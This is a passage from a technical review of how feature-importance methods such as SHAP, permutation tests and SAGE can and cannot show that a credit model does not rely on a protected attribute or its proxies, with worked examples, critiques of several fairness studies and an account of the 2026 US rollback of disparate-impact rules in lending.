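The paper's figure that 96 percent of people in the sample face discrimination is poor evidence of direct use of protected attributes. It counts everyone whose prediction, averaged over the possible values of those attributes, has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) above 0.1 bits. If a model gave everyone a probability of 50 percent, regardless of race, sex or age, its predictions would have the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and it would count as discriminating against everyone.

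### Proxies that change rank

An auditor who knows about proxies might check their SHAP scores instead. If postcode ranks below income, the auditor might conclude that the model relies mainly on income. Caraker and colleagues apply their result on unstable rankings to this kind of audit. If a proxy and an ordinary feature are collinear and about equally important on average over training runs, the random seed determines which one ranks higher in a given model. An audit of one model then has a close to 50% chance of flagging the proxy, and audits of two separately trained models would disagree about half the time.

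The theorem as Caraker and colleagues state it is too broad. For an audit of one model at the usual 5 percent significance level, it allows an average gap between the two scores of at least 1.6 times the gap's standard deviation. Their formula for reversals implies that, with a gap of that size, the same feature would rank higher in about 95 percent of models and two audits would disagree only about 10 percent of the time. The coin-flip result holds only for features whose scores are very nearly tied.

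They give the example of a hypothetical credit model in which postcode ranks third after one training run and eighth after another. They conclude that the audit depends on the seed and not on how much the model relies on the protected attribute. But the seed matters because it produces a different model. Two auditors who calculated exact SHAP values for the same deployed model, on the same data, would get the same ranking, and it would correctly describe how that model scores applicants. Neither auditor could assume that the ranking would stay the same after the next retraining.

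The ranking can also change without changing how the groups fare. If postcode and income were nearly copies of each other, moving weight from one to the other would leave almost every decision the same, so the demographic parity gap would barely change. An auditor interested in outcomes can measure that gap directly. Caraker and colleagues give correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for postcode and income. At that level the decisions could differ more, so the gap would be worth measuring again after each retraining.

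An audit is less reliable when there are several protected attributes. Caraker and colleagues calculate that if each of three attributes has a proxy that is tied with an ordinary feature, an audit of one model gets all three orderings right only one time in eight. This assumes that the three orderings are independent, and that features tied on average have a right order. They again propose DASH, which doesn't describe the deployed model.

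### Use and effect in law

US law makes a similar distinction between use and effect. Disparate treatment means that a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. A SHAP score for the protected attribute is some evidence about disparate treatment, but assessing disparate impact requires comparing outcomes, for example with the demographic parity gap, and then arguing whether the policy is justified.

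In 2026, US regulators reduced the role of disparate impact in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. From 1977, the regulation referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the 2026 change. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, published a rule removing this test from July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

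On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, still have their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

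National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says the rule in practice shifts mortgage lenders' risk from statistical outcomes towards how they make and document loan decisions. This could encourage lenders to offer a SHAP score of zero as proof that they didn't use a protected attribute. The score would be relevant evidence of which inputs the model uses, but a lender could also discriminate intentionally by choosing a proxy such as postcode, and a SHAP score can't show why someone put it in the model.

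Regulation B also requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and none of the three changes Cooley lists concerns this duty. Retraining a model can change these reasons. In an example by Caraker and colleagues with income and debt-to-income ratio, 28 percent of the stated reasons changed across models when the correlation between the two features was 0.9, none changed at 0.5 to 0.7, and 20 percent changed at 0.3. The risk therefore depends on both the correlation between the two features and how far apart they are in importance.

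Caraker and colleagues read Article 13 of the EU AI Act as requiring providers to disclose any situation in which they can foresee a danger to people's health, safety or basic rights, and they count relying on unstable SHAP-based proxy audits as one. This is their interpretation, not a court's, and it is easier to defend if the provider itself relies on such an audit to show that its system doesn't discriminate.

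## Which tests can show that a model does not need a feature?

A lender can test directly whether its model needs postcode by removing postcode and measuring what changes. Such tests differ in how they remove the feature and what they measure afterwards, so they can give different results for the same feature. A null result supports only some of the five meanings of "unimportant".

### Two copies of the same column

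The lender's file with two identical income columns shows how much the tests' results can differ. In a version by Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome $x$ has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and both columns equal $x$. The model averages the two columns, which predicts every outcome perfectly, so its mean squared error is 0.

The simplest test changes one feature and keeps the other fixed. Raising the first copy by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5.

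Permutation importance shuffles one column across the test cases, without changing the model or the other columns, and measures how much the error rises. Shuffling the first copy replaces $x$ with another case's value $x'$. The prediction becomes $(x'+x)/2$, which is off by $(x'-x)/2$. The difference between two independent standard normal values has variance 2, so the mean squared error is 2/4 = 0.5.

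Conditional permutation importance also replaces the feature's values, but it draws the new ones from their distribution given the other features. Here the second copy determines the first, so each new value equals the old one and the error stays at 0. With real data, the analyst has to estimate this distribution. One common method predicts the feature from the others and then adds the prediction error of a randomly chosen case.

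Leave-one-out retraining trains a new model without the first copy. The new model uses the second copy instead, so its error is 0. Without either copy, a model can do no better than predict the average every time, so its error is 1, the variance of the outcome.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies Shapley's formula to a model's predictive performance instead of to a single prediction. The value of a set of features is how much knowing them reduces the model's error. If SAGE fills in missing features from their conditional distribution, the copy that comes first reduces the error from 1 to 0 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. If SAGE ignores the correlation, the first copy reduces the error by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, so each still gets 0.5.

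Each copy's SHAP value is $x/2$. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.8, so each copy's aggregate SHAP is about 0.4.

| Test | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the first copy by 1 | Change in prediction | 0.5 |
| Permuting the first copy | Rise in mean squared error | 0.5 |
| Conditionally permuting the first copy | Rise in mean squared error | 0 |
| Retraining without the first copy | Rise in mean squared error | 0 |
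| Retraining without either copy | Rise in mean squared error | 1 |
| SAGE, each copy | Share of the reduction in error | 0.5 |
| Aggregate SHAP, each copy | Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.4 |

The second copy gets the same zeros as the first, but the model needs at least one of them. An analyst should therefore repeat the test after each removal or test correlated features as a group. Retraining is the better way to test a group here. Shuffling both copies in the same order gives an error of 2, while retraining without them gives an error of 1. This is because the old model still gives full weight to values that now come from other cases, while the retrained model predicts the average.

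### Changes in error and changes in predictions

These tests usually measure error, which makes them poor evidence about whether a model relies on a feature. Suppose a feature and the outcome are independent and standard normal, and the model outputs the feature as its prediction. The model's mean squared error is 2, and shuffling the feature leaves it at 2. The permutation importance is therefore zero, even though shuffling changes nearly every prediction and the feature's aggregate SHAP is 0.8.

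Permutation importance can also make a feature look important when the model does not need it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that subtracts one of two identical columns from the other, where neither is related to the outcome. The model always outputs 0, and its error is 1. Shuffling one column raises the error to 3, so that column gets an importance of 2 even though it affects no real prediction. The paper reports a similar result for a linear model trained on simulated data. The model included the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$ for two nearly identical, irrelevant features, and permutation importance counted both as relevant.

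To test for reliance, the lender can instead permute the feature conditionally and compare the predictions before and after. Write $\tilde X$ for a case in which feature $j$ has been redrawn, $X_{-j}$ for the other features, and $g$ for the best imitation of the model that uses only those. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-f(\tilde X))^2\bigr]=2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_{-j}))^2\bigr].$$

Half the mean squared change equals the error that the lender would make by imitating the model without the feature. This is because $g$ is the model's average output among cases with the same other features, and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

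This test ranks the features correctly in the four-point example, unlike interventional SHAP. In the two cases where feature 2 equals 1, the outputs are 1 and −1. Redrawing feature 1 in those cases has a 50% chance of changing the output by 2, so the mean squared change over all four cases is 1 and the imitation error is 0.5. Redrawing feature 2 never changes the output.

This result has no factor of $d^2$ and applies to real cases, unlike the bound that Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove for shuffled data. But the test depends on an estimate of the conditional distribution, which may be poor for a feature with many values, such as postcode.

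### A test for each claim

The table matches each of the five claims to tests that bear on it.

| Claim about the feature | Test | What a null result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function never varies with it | Change the feature alone, for many settings of the others | The output is constant over the combinations tried | Combinations not tried |
| The model does not rely on it for inputs that occur | Permutation, comparing predictions | The other features are enough to compute the output | Rare cases; a positive result may come only from impossible combinations |
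| The same | Conditional permutation, comparing predictions | The same | Rare cases; errors in the estimated distribution |
| A retrained model would do as well without it | Leave-one-out retraining | This training procedure does not need the feature | Whether the current model uses it; whether its substitutes can go too |
| The same, for several correlated features | Retraining without the whole group | The procedure needs none of them | Whether the current model uses them |
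| It carries no information about the outcome beyond the other features | Conditional permutation or leave-one-out retraining, comparing errors | The model found nothing extra in the feature | Information that the model missed; information the feature carries alone |
| It carries no information alone or in any combination | SAGE with conditional filling-in | The feature improved no coalition, if the model is optimal | Cancellation, if the model is not optimal |
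| The protected attribute behind it does not affect decisions | Permutation or retraining, comparing a fairness measure, as Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, do | The feature adds little to that measure | Other proxies and other measures |

The claims about information are the hardest to support with a null result. Ewald and colleagues show that if conditional permutation changes the error, the feature carries information that the others lack, even if the model is poor. An unchanged error supports the conclusion that the feature carries no such information only if the model is optimal under log loss, which scores predicted probabilities and is lowest when they are all correct. Otherwise, the model may have failed to learn from the feature. Ewald and colleagues consider it virtually impossible in practice to know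 that a model is optimal.

With an optimal model and log loss, a SAGE score of zero is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't need a feature than a SHAP score of zero is. Each contribution to the SAGE score is then an amount of information, which can't be negative, so contributions can't cancel. With a poor model, some contributions can be negative and cancel positive ones. The model that outputs an irrelevant feature has an error of 2, while always predicting the average has an error of 1, so SAGE gives the feature a score of −1.

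Estimation errors affect the tests differently. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that conditional permutation can identify an uninformative feature if either the model does not use it or the estimated conditional distribution is accurate. Leave-one-out retraining compares two separately trained models, so it is reliable only if both are accurate or their errors happen to cancel.

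### Failing to find an effect

In a simulation in *xplainfi*, the outcome is $2x_1+x_3$ plus noise. The feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ is unrelated to the outcome and the other features. With a random forest, conditional permutation raised the error by 3.06 for $x_1$ and 1.87 for $x_3$. The increases for $x_2$ and $x_4$ were below 0.004, and neither was statistically significant.

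Leave-one-out retraining gave $x_2$ and $x_4$ scores that were less than 1 percent of the score for $x_3$, yet both were statistically significant, with p-values below one in ten million. This is probably because the random forest software uses the number of available features to set how many it considers at each split, so removing even a useless column changes how the forest trains.

Small samples have the opposite problem, because a feature that matters can easily fail to reach significance. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. A lender that reports "no significant loss of accuracy without postcode" may have tested too few applicants to detect a loss.

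An equivalence test can tell these situations apart. The lender first sets a margin, the largest effect that would not matter. It then calculates a confidence interval for the effect and concludes that the feature is unimportant only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The standard version runs two one-sided tests, one against a large positive effect and one against a large negative effect. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the method for psychologists.

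Only the upper limit matters for a loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender decides that a loss of 0.5 percentage points is acceptable and retrains its model without postcode. It then tests both models on applicants who were not in either model's training data.

| Applicants tested | Correct only with postcode | Correct only without postcode | Estimated loss | Upper end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
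| 400 | 3 | 3 | 0 | about 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 75 | 75 | 0 | about 0.2 points |

The estimated loss is zero in both rows. With 400 applicants, however, the data are compatible with a loss of 1 point, twice the margin, so the lender can't conclude anything. With 10,000, it can conclude that these two models are equally accurate for its purposes.

*Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) develops a one-sided test of this kind for $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. The same reasoning works for reliance, with the margin set on the share of decisions that change when the lender conditionally permutes postcode.

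There is no universal rule for choosing the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision, and want authors to state and justify the margin they choose. For example, regulators treat two drugs as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. To set its margin, a lender could compare the cost of extra defaults with the cost of collecting postcodes and defending their use. If it chose the margin after seeing the interval, it could make almost any feature pass the test.

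The interval in the table also applies to only two trained models. A claim about the training procedure requires repeated training on different samples. These samples overlap, and an interval that ignores the overlap is too narrow. *xplainfi* can correct for this and describes a recommended set-up of about 15 repetitions, but the corrected intervals are still imperfect.

Ordinary significance tests can also fail when a feature's true importance is exactly zero. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, explain that the variance of the estimated importance then vanishes too, which invalidates the t-test for both leave-one-out retraining and conditional permutation. An equivalence test is less exposed to this problem because it must avoid wrongly calling a feature unimportant when its importance is at or above the margin, where the variance is normally positive.

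To support discarding a feature, the lender needs an equivalence test that rejects the hypothesis that the feature's importance is at least as large as a margin. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) also uses a margin, but it tests the hypothesis that the importance lies between zero and the margin. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the feature matters, but failing to reject it doesn't show that the feature is unimportant.

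Newer tests of conditional independence are also designed to find features that matter. The semi-knockoffs method replaces a feature's values twice, once using a prediction from the other features and once using a prediction from the other features and the outcome. If the feature carries no extra information, the model's errors have the same distribution both times. If it does, the second replacement tends to be closer to the feature's true values. The method works with any trained model and needs no separate test data. It can limit the expected share of useless features among those it selects, but it does not guarantee a similar limit on useful features among those it leaves out, so a lender that discards the unselected features could lose useful ones.

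### SHAP rankings as a way to select features

Feature selection often needs only a good ranking, and SHAP might provide one even if a low score doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant. Kwon and Zou tested this for single predictions in *WeightedSHAP* (2022). They ranked the features by absolute conditional SHAP value, revealed them in that order, and measured how quickly the expected prediction approached the actual one.

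One of Kwon and Zou's models is $1.5x_1+x_2$, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-2$, the prediction is −0.5. By the formula for two correlated features, the SHAP values are 2.7 and −3.2, so feature 2 ranks first. But feature 1 alone gives a better estimate of the prediction. The expected prediction is 2.1 given only feature 1, which is off by 2.6, and −3.8 given only feature 2, which is off by 3.3. Kwon and Zou found that the region where SHAP ranks the wrong feature first grows with the correlation.

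They also simulated a linear model with 100 equally correlated features. A feature's last contribution is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known after all the others. Ranking features by last contribution recovered the predictions faster than ranking them by SHAP, and the advantage was larger at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2.

It is still unsafe to discard features because their last contribution is small. In the two-copies example, it is zero for both copies. Kwon and Zou warn that relying on a single kind of contribution can be unstable, and they propose a weighted average of the different kinds, with weights learned from the data. Their criterion also measures how well features reproduce an existing model's predictions, so it does not show which features would produce the most accurate new model.

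The 2026 simulations by Raskutti and colleagues compare methods on this broader question, using SAGE instead of aggregate SHAP. Each dataset had six structured features and twelve irrelevant ones. The results depended heavily on how the structured features were related:

| Structure of the data | What the methods did |
|---|---|
| Pairs of near-copies, both used | Leave-one-out scores were so low that the useful features were hard to tell from noise; permutation gave both copies high scores |
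| Chains in which only the last feature directly affects the outcome | SAGE gave high scores to earlier features that add nothing once the last is known |
| Features that matter only in combination | Leave-one-out retraining largely missed them, because the retrained models did not learn the interactions well enough |

They also tested the method from *MinShap* (2026), which replaces the average in Shapley's formula with the smallest contribution. It correctly gave no importance to the earlier features in the chains. But it also gave zero to every feature that mattered only in combination, because such a feature contributes nothing when it is revealed first. SAGE avoids this mistake by averaging the contributions, though the averaging also makes it overrate redundant features.

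Real data can produce similar disagreements. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Permutation and leave-one-out retraining agreed on four of the six most important features, including temperature and season, but ranked them differently. Leave-one-out retraining gives a low score to any feature the others can replace, so the rankings can differ without either being wrong.

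There is still little evidence about which method selects features best. In 2024, Ewald and colleagues found no extensive benchmarks of global importance methods. Benchmarking is difficult partly because researchers know each feature's true role only in simulations, and even there they can disagree about how large its importance should be. A lender can still use a ranking without knowing which method is best. It can retrain the model on only the features the ranking suggests, then run an equivalence test against the full model on applicants whose data wasn't used to select the features.

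## Are low-bias features also predictive?

If features that add little bias usually also predicted well, a lender could make its model fairer without losing much accuracy. Whether they predict well depends on how the lender measures bias, and common fairness measures can give opposite results even for the same feature.

### One feature under three measures

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 60 percent of applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B would repay a loan. A yes/no feature predicts whether an applicant would repay, and it is wrong with probability $q$ in both groups. A lender that approves everyone with a "yes" and rejects everyone else decides correctly for a fraction $1-q$ of applicants.

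The approvals in group A consist of the good borrowers whom the feature reports correctly and the bad ones whom it reports wrongly, which gives an approval rate of $0.6(1-q)+0.4q=0.6-0.2q$. The rate in group B is $0.4(1-q)+0.6q=0.4+0.2q$. The demographic parity gap is therefore

$$0.2\,(1-2q).$$

The equalized odds gap is zero for every $q$ because, in both groups, the lender approves a share $1-q$ of good borrowers and a share $q$ of bad borrowers.

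A third measure, predictive parity, is met when a favourable prediction is equally reliable in both groups. Here, that means the same share of approved applicants repay in each group.

| Error rate $q$ | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 16 points | 0 | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 8 points | 0 | 17 points |
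| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

A coin toss is the least biased feature in the table under demographic parity and the most biased under predictive parity. All four features are equally unbiased under equalized odds, so a low bias score on that measure doesn't distinguish a perfect predictor from noise.

A feature with no demographic parity gap can still be useful if its errors differ between the groups. Suppose a feature marks 50 of every 100 applicants in each group as good borrowers. In group A it marks 50 of the 60 good borrowers, and in group B it marks all 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones. The feature is right 90 percent of the time and has no parity gap, but its equalized odds gap is 17 points. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) describe this drawback of demographic parity: when base rates differ, a decision-maker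 can satisfy it by selecting unqualified members of the disadvantaged group until the selection rates match.

Equally accurate features can also differ in bias. If the feature is wrong for 15 percent of applicants in both groups, it has an accuracy of 85 percent, a parity gap of 14 points and an equalized odds gap of zero. If it is wrong for 5 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, the accuracy and parity gap stay the same, but the equalized odds gap rises to 20 points.

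The conflict between accuracy and demographic parity in the table comes from the 20-point difference in repayment rates. If the rates were equal, which is rare in real lending data, a feature with the same error rate in both groups would have no parity gap, however accurate it was. Daish and colleagues created data with equal outcome rates across groups for an experiment on parole decisions. They took records of US defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and copied each criminal history and its outcome to both sexes and both racial groups in the study. A prediction based only on criminal history would therefore have no parity gap between these groups.

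### Scoring features for fairness

A model usually combines many features, and its parity gap isn't the sum of their separate gaps. Little and colleagues therefore score a feature by what happens to the model's bias without it:

$$\text{score}(j)=h(\text{model without feature } j)-h(\text{model with feature } j),$$

where $h$ is any measure of bias, such as the demographic parity gap. A negative score means that the feature adds bias. If $h$ is the error rate instead, the formula gives an accuracy score, and a positive value means that the feature helps prediction.

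They remove a feature in two ways. For the permutation score, they shuffle its column and, unlike in ordinary permutation importance, train a new model on the shuffled data. For the occlusion score, they use leave-one-out retraining. For tables with many columns, their shortcut is to train thousands of small models, each on a random sample of rows and columns called a minipatch. They then compare the average bias of the models that lack the feature with the average bias of all the models. They use the same models to score every feature.

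Using minipatches instead of full leave-one-out retraining changes what the score measures. If each small model uses a fifth of the columns, a model that lacks one feature usually lacks its closest substitute too. Full retraining gives each of two identical income columns a score of zero, but minipatches would give both a positive score. The score also describes the small models, which may behave differently from the one a lender deploys.

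Little and colleagues tested both scores on simulated data with 1,000 cases and ten features. The first five features determined the outcome, and the other five were noise. The first two also had a higher average in one of the two groups. As intended, the first two features got strongly negative fairness scores, and the first five got positive accuracy scores. The third, fourth and fifth features were unrelated to the group but still predicted the outcome, so low-bias features can be predictive. But the simulation was designed to include such features, so it can't show how common they are.

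A predictive feature that is unrelated to the group can reduce the parity gap. Suppose a lender's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B. If the lender approves scores above 0, it approves 84 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B, a gap of 68 points. Now the lender adds to the score an independent feature with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The approval rates become 76 and 24 percent, and the gap falls to 52 points, so removing the feature would increase the bias.

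Little and colleagues trained 2,000 small random forests on each of two real, public datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. On the Adult income data, the most biased feature was being a husband, which directly reveals gender. Capital gains were among the most predictive features. Weekly working hours were both highly predictive and biased, so removing them would probably make the model fairer but less accurate. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks, loan duration and amount were both predictive and fair.

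Little and colleagues suggest that financial characteristics are more evenly distributed between the groups in the credit data. Differences in base rates are another possible explanation. In Adult, about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earn more than $50,000. In German Credit, about 72 percent of men and 65 percent of women are good risks. A perfect predictor would therefore have a parity gap of about 20 points in Adult but only about 7 in German Credit. The overall fairness scores were 0.85 for the Adult model and 0.94 for the credit model. If these are one minus the parity gap, as they seem to be, the gaps were 15 and 6 points. Loan duration may therefore look fair partly because an accurate model of credit risk can't have a large parity gap between men and women in this data.

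### Loan purpose in mortgage data

Mortgage data are less encouraging. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, studied 446,902 applications made in New York State in 2017. They trained four kinds of model, without using race, to predict whether the lender would decline an application, then retrained them with one feature removed at a time. Their fairness score is higher when prediction errors, added up from smallest to largest, accumulate similarly in the two racial groups.

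The purpose of the loan had by far the largest effect on the fairness score. Removing it raised the score in all four models but lowered the AUC of the logistic regression from 0.68 to 0.60. In these results, most low-bias features, meaning those with little effect on the score, also contributed little to prediction. For instance, removing the co-applicant's sex from the logistic regression changed the fairness score by 0.001 and the AUC by 0.003.

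However, Atif and Giudici's fairness score is unreliable when one group is much larger than the other, and here the groups made up 91 and 9 percent of applications. In a simulation with a similar imbalance, they added random noise to a logistic regression's predictions for the minority group. This doubled that group's average error, yet the fairness score rose from 0.59 to 0.72. They therefore also calculated a disparity statistic that corrects for group size and used it to compare models. The two measures give conflicting results for loan purpose.

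| Model | Fairness score with loan purpose | Fairness score without it | Corrected disparity with loan purpose | Corrected disparity without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.69 | 79 | 137 |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 19 | 41 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.66 | 0.67 | 73 | 94 |
| Neural network | 0.66 | 0.67 | 70 | 90 |

Removing loan purpose improves the fairness score, but it worsens the corrected disparity in every model. The minority population of the applicant's neighbourhood is an obvious proxy for race. In three of the four models, removing this feature slightly lowers the fairness score, as if it had been reducing bias, but also lowers the corrected disparity. Atif and Giudici base their conclusions about individual features on the fairness score, so their finding that loan purpose adds the most bias is doubtful.

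The outcome in the mortgage data is the lender's own decision, so a "predictive" feature is one that predicts whom lenders turned down in 2017, and those decisions may reflect bias. A feature with a small average effect can also have a large effect on some applicants. Atif and Giudici cite a study by Babaei and colleagues in which race seemed to have little influence on mortgage predictions overall but a strong influence for large loans.

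### An early attempt to rank features by bias

An older study, *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (Openja, Laberge and Khomh, 2023), seems to answer the question directly because it ranks the same features by both bias and SHAP. Its goal was to find every feature that might introduce bias, including those nobody had thought of as sensitive, so that experts in the field could decide which influences were acceptable.

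Logistic regressions trained on four public datasets predicted the grades of Portuguese secondary-school students, heart disease in Cleveland patients, reoffending among defendants in the COMPAS data, and whether a Portuguese bank's customers would open a term deposit after a marketing call.

To measure a feature's direct influence, Openja and colleagues divided its range into two halves. They selected between 10 and 70 percent of the test cases and replaced the feature's value in each with a random value from the other half, unless this changed the case too much. They then used four standard distance measures to compare the distributions of predictions before and after this "single swap".

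A "double swap" was meant to include indirect influence, such as an effect of sex on grades that runs through study time. This requires an order in which features can affect one another. For the student data, Openja and colleagues put sex first and age second, and a rule based on how frequently values occur ordered the rest. They then paired each feature with every later feature and calculated two distances for each pair:

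- how far the predictions move when the earlier feature is swapped, with the later one already swapped
- how far they move when the later feature is swapped, with the earlier one already swapped

The sum of both distances over all the later features determined the earlier feature's bias rank. Openja and colleagues compared this rank with the feature's rank by aggregate SHAP and labelled the most notable features as more or less bias-inducing and more or less important. They suggested that features with high bias and low importance could be removed, while those with high bias and high importance needed a better remedy. The table shows some of the 23 features in the student data and uses the Hellinger distance, one of the four measures.

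| Feature | Bias rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's education | 1 | 1 |
| Sex | 2 | 21 |
| Health | 3 | 3 |
| Extracurricular activities | 7 | 22 |
| Plans for higher education | 21 | 4 |
| Absences | 22 | 2 |
| Guardian | 23 | 19 |

Taken at face value, the ranks show that a low-bias feature can be among the most predictive, like absences, or the least, like guardian. The other datasets look mixed too. The two features with the lowest bias ranks came 5th and 11th of 12 for SHAP in the heart data, and 6th and 7th of 9 in the bank data.

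In the COMPAS data, sex and race had the lowest bias ranks (but the text describing the corresponding chart puts them second and third from the top). Such low ranks are strange for a dataset that Openja and colleagues describe as known for its racial disparities, and they suggest that the ranking measures something other than bias.

### What the bias ranking measures

Openja and colleagues call a feature bias-inducing if swapping its values changes the predictions a lot. They don't compare groups at this stage. The number of major blood vessels recorded for the patient is one of the most "bias-inducing" features in the heart data, but it is also a sensible basis for a prediction. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly from a single blood test would also count as biased, since swapping the test results would change its predictions.

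The double swap adds another problem, because half of each pair's score is the effect of swapping the later feature. This effect counts toward the earlier feature's score even if the earlier feature has no influence on the later one. Even the score of a feature that the model never used would include the effects of all the features after it. In the COMPAS results, race, sex and the number of prior offences each have a distance of 0.87 when paired with charge severity, as one would expect if the distance mainly reflected swapping charge severity.

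Features early in the order have more later features to collect from, and they tend to rank higher for bias. Across the 17 student features with published ranks, the correlation between place in the order and bias rank is 0.96. Sex comes first, with 22 features after it, and absences comes last. In the single swap, which doesn't use the order, absences was among the three most influential features and sex was among the least influential. The apparent finding that absences is predictive but low-bias therefore reflects little more than its place in the order. Openja and colleagues acknowledge that the order strongly affects the double-swap results and that a different order would probably change the ranking.

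Some of the published distances also don't match the stated method. The Hellinger distance between two distributions is at most 1, so the two distances for a pair add up to at most 2. The COMPAS results include a value of 2.58, which must be on a different scale.

Openja and colleagues also miscalculated how well the bias ranks agree with the SHAP ranks. They intended to use Spearman's rank correlation, which for $m$ features is

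$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Their formula omits the 6. Without it, two exactly opposite rankings score about 0.67 and two unrelated ones about 0.83, so any result looks like close agreement. The table gives the reported values for the Hellinger distance and the values with the 6 restored.

| Dataset | SHAP and single swap, reported | Corrected | SHAP and double swap, reported | Corrected |
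|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.897 | 0.38 | 0.862 | 0.17 |
| Heart | 0.985 | 0.91 | 0.879 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS | 0.933 | 0.60 | 0.983 | 0.90 |
| Bank | 0.917 | 0.50 | 0.836 | 0.02 |

The published COMPAS ranks confirm the error. The two rankings are identical except that race and sex are swapped, so their Spearman correlation is 0.90. Leaving the factor of 6 out of Spearman's formula gives 0.983 instead.

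The correction weakens the study's claim that the single swap can stand in for SHAP, since the two agree closely only in the heart data. It also strengthens, in every dataset except COMPAS, the claim that the double-swap ranks differ from the SHAP ranks. But the double-swap ranks don't measure bias, so this difference provides little evidence about whether low-bias features are predictive.

### What happened when features were removed

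Openja and colleagues also ran a removal test, which comes closer to measuring how much a feature contributes to bias. They removed one feature at a time, retrained the model, and compared several fairness measures before and after. They counted a change as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant and not negligible in size. The table gives the fairness wins, ties and losses for three of the datasets, grouped by the labels from the rankings.

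| Dataset | More biased, less important | More biased, more important | Less biased, more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Activities 0/21/1, sex 0/14/8 | Mother's education 0/12/10, health 0/11/11 | Absences 0/16/6 |
| Heart | Resting electrocardiogram 0/9/2, age 0/10/1 | Major vessels 0/4/7, "thal" (a test result) 0/7/4 | "Oldpeak" (an exercise test result) 0/10/1 |
| Bank | Personal loan 0/8/0, credit in default 0/8/0 | Length of last call 0/4/4 | Housing loan 0/8/0 |

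In the COMPAS data, removing race gave four ties, and removing age gave three ties and a loss. Removing sex, prior offences or charge severity gave two ties and two losses each. Across the four datasets, the 217 comparisons gave 155 ties, 62 losses and no wins.

If the labels identified bias correctly, removing the "more biased, less important" features should have made the models fairer, but it never did so significantly. In the student model, removing sex caused more losses than removing absences, the supposedly less biased feature. Atif and Giudici describe a 2026 credit-scoring study by Hurlin and colleagues, which also found that removing a feature and retraining didn't necessarily restore fairness, partly because correlated features took its place.

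The ties are weak evidence that removing a feature had no effect, because the test seems to miss even large changes. When Openja and colleagues removed the length of the last call from the bank model, its accuracy fell from 68.5 to 51.9 percent, but the test result for performance was still a tie.

The comparisons also cover much more than protected groups, because Openja and colleagues grouped people by each of the remaining features in turn. In the heart model, a difference in predictions between patients with and without exercise-induced chest pain therefore counted as unfairness, although a useful model should make different predictions for these two groups.

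### A score that hardly counts fairness

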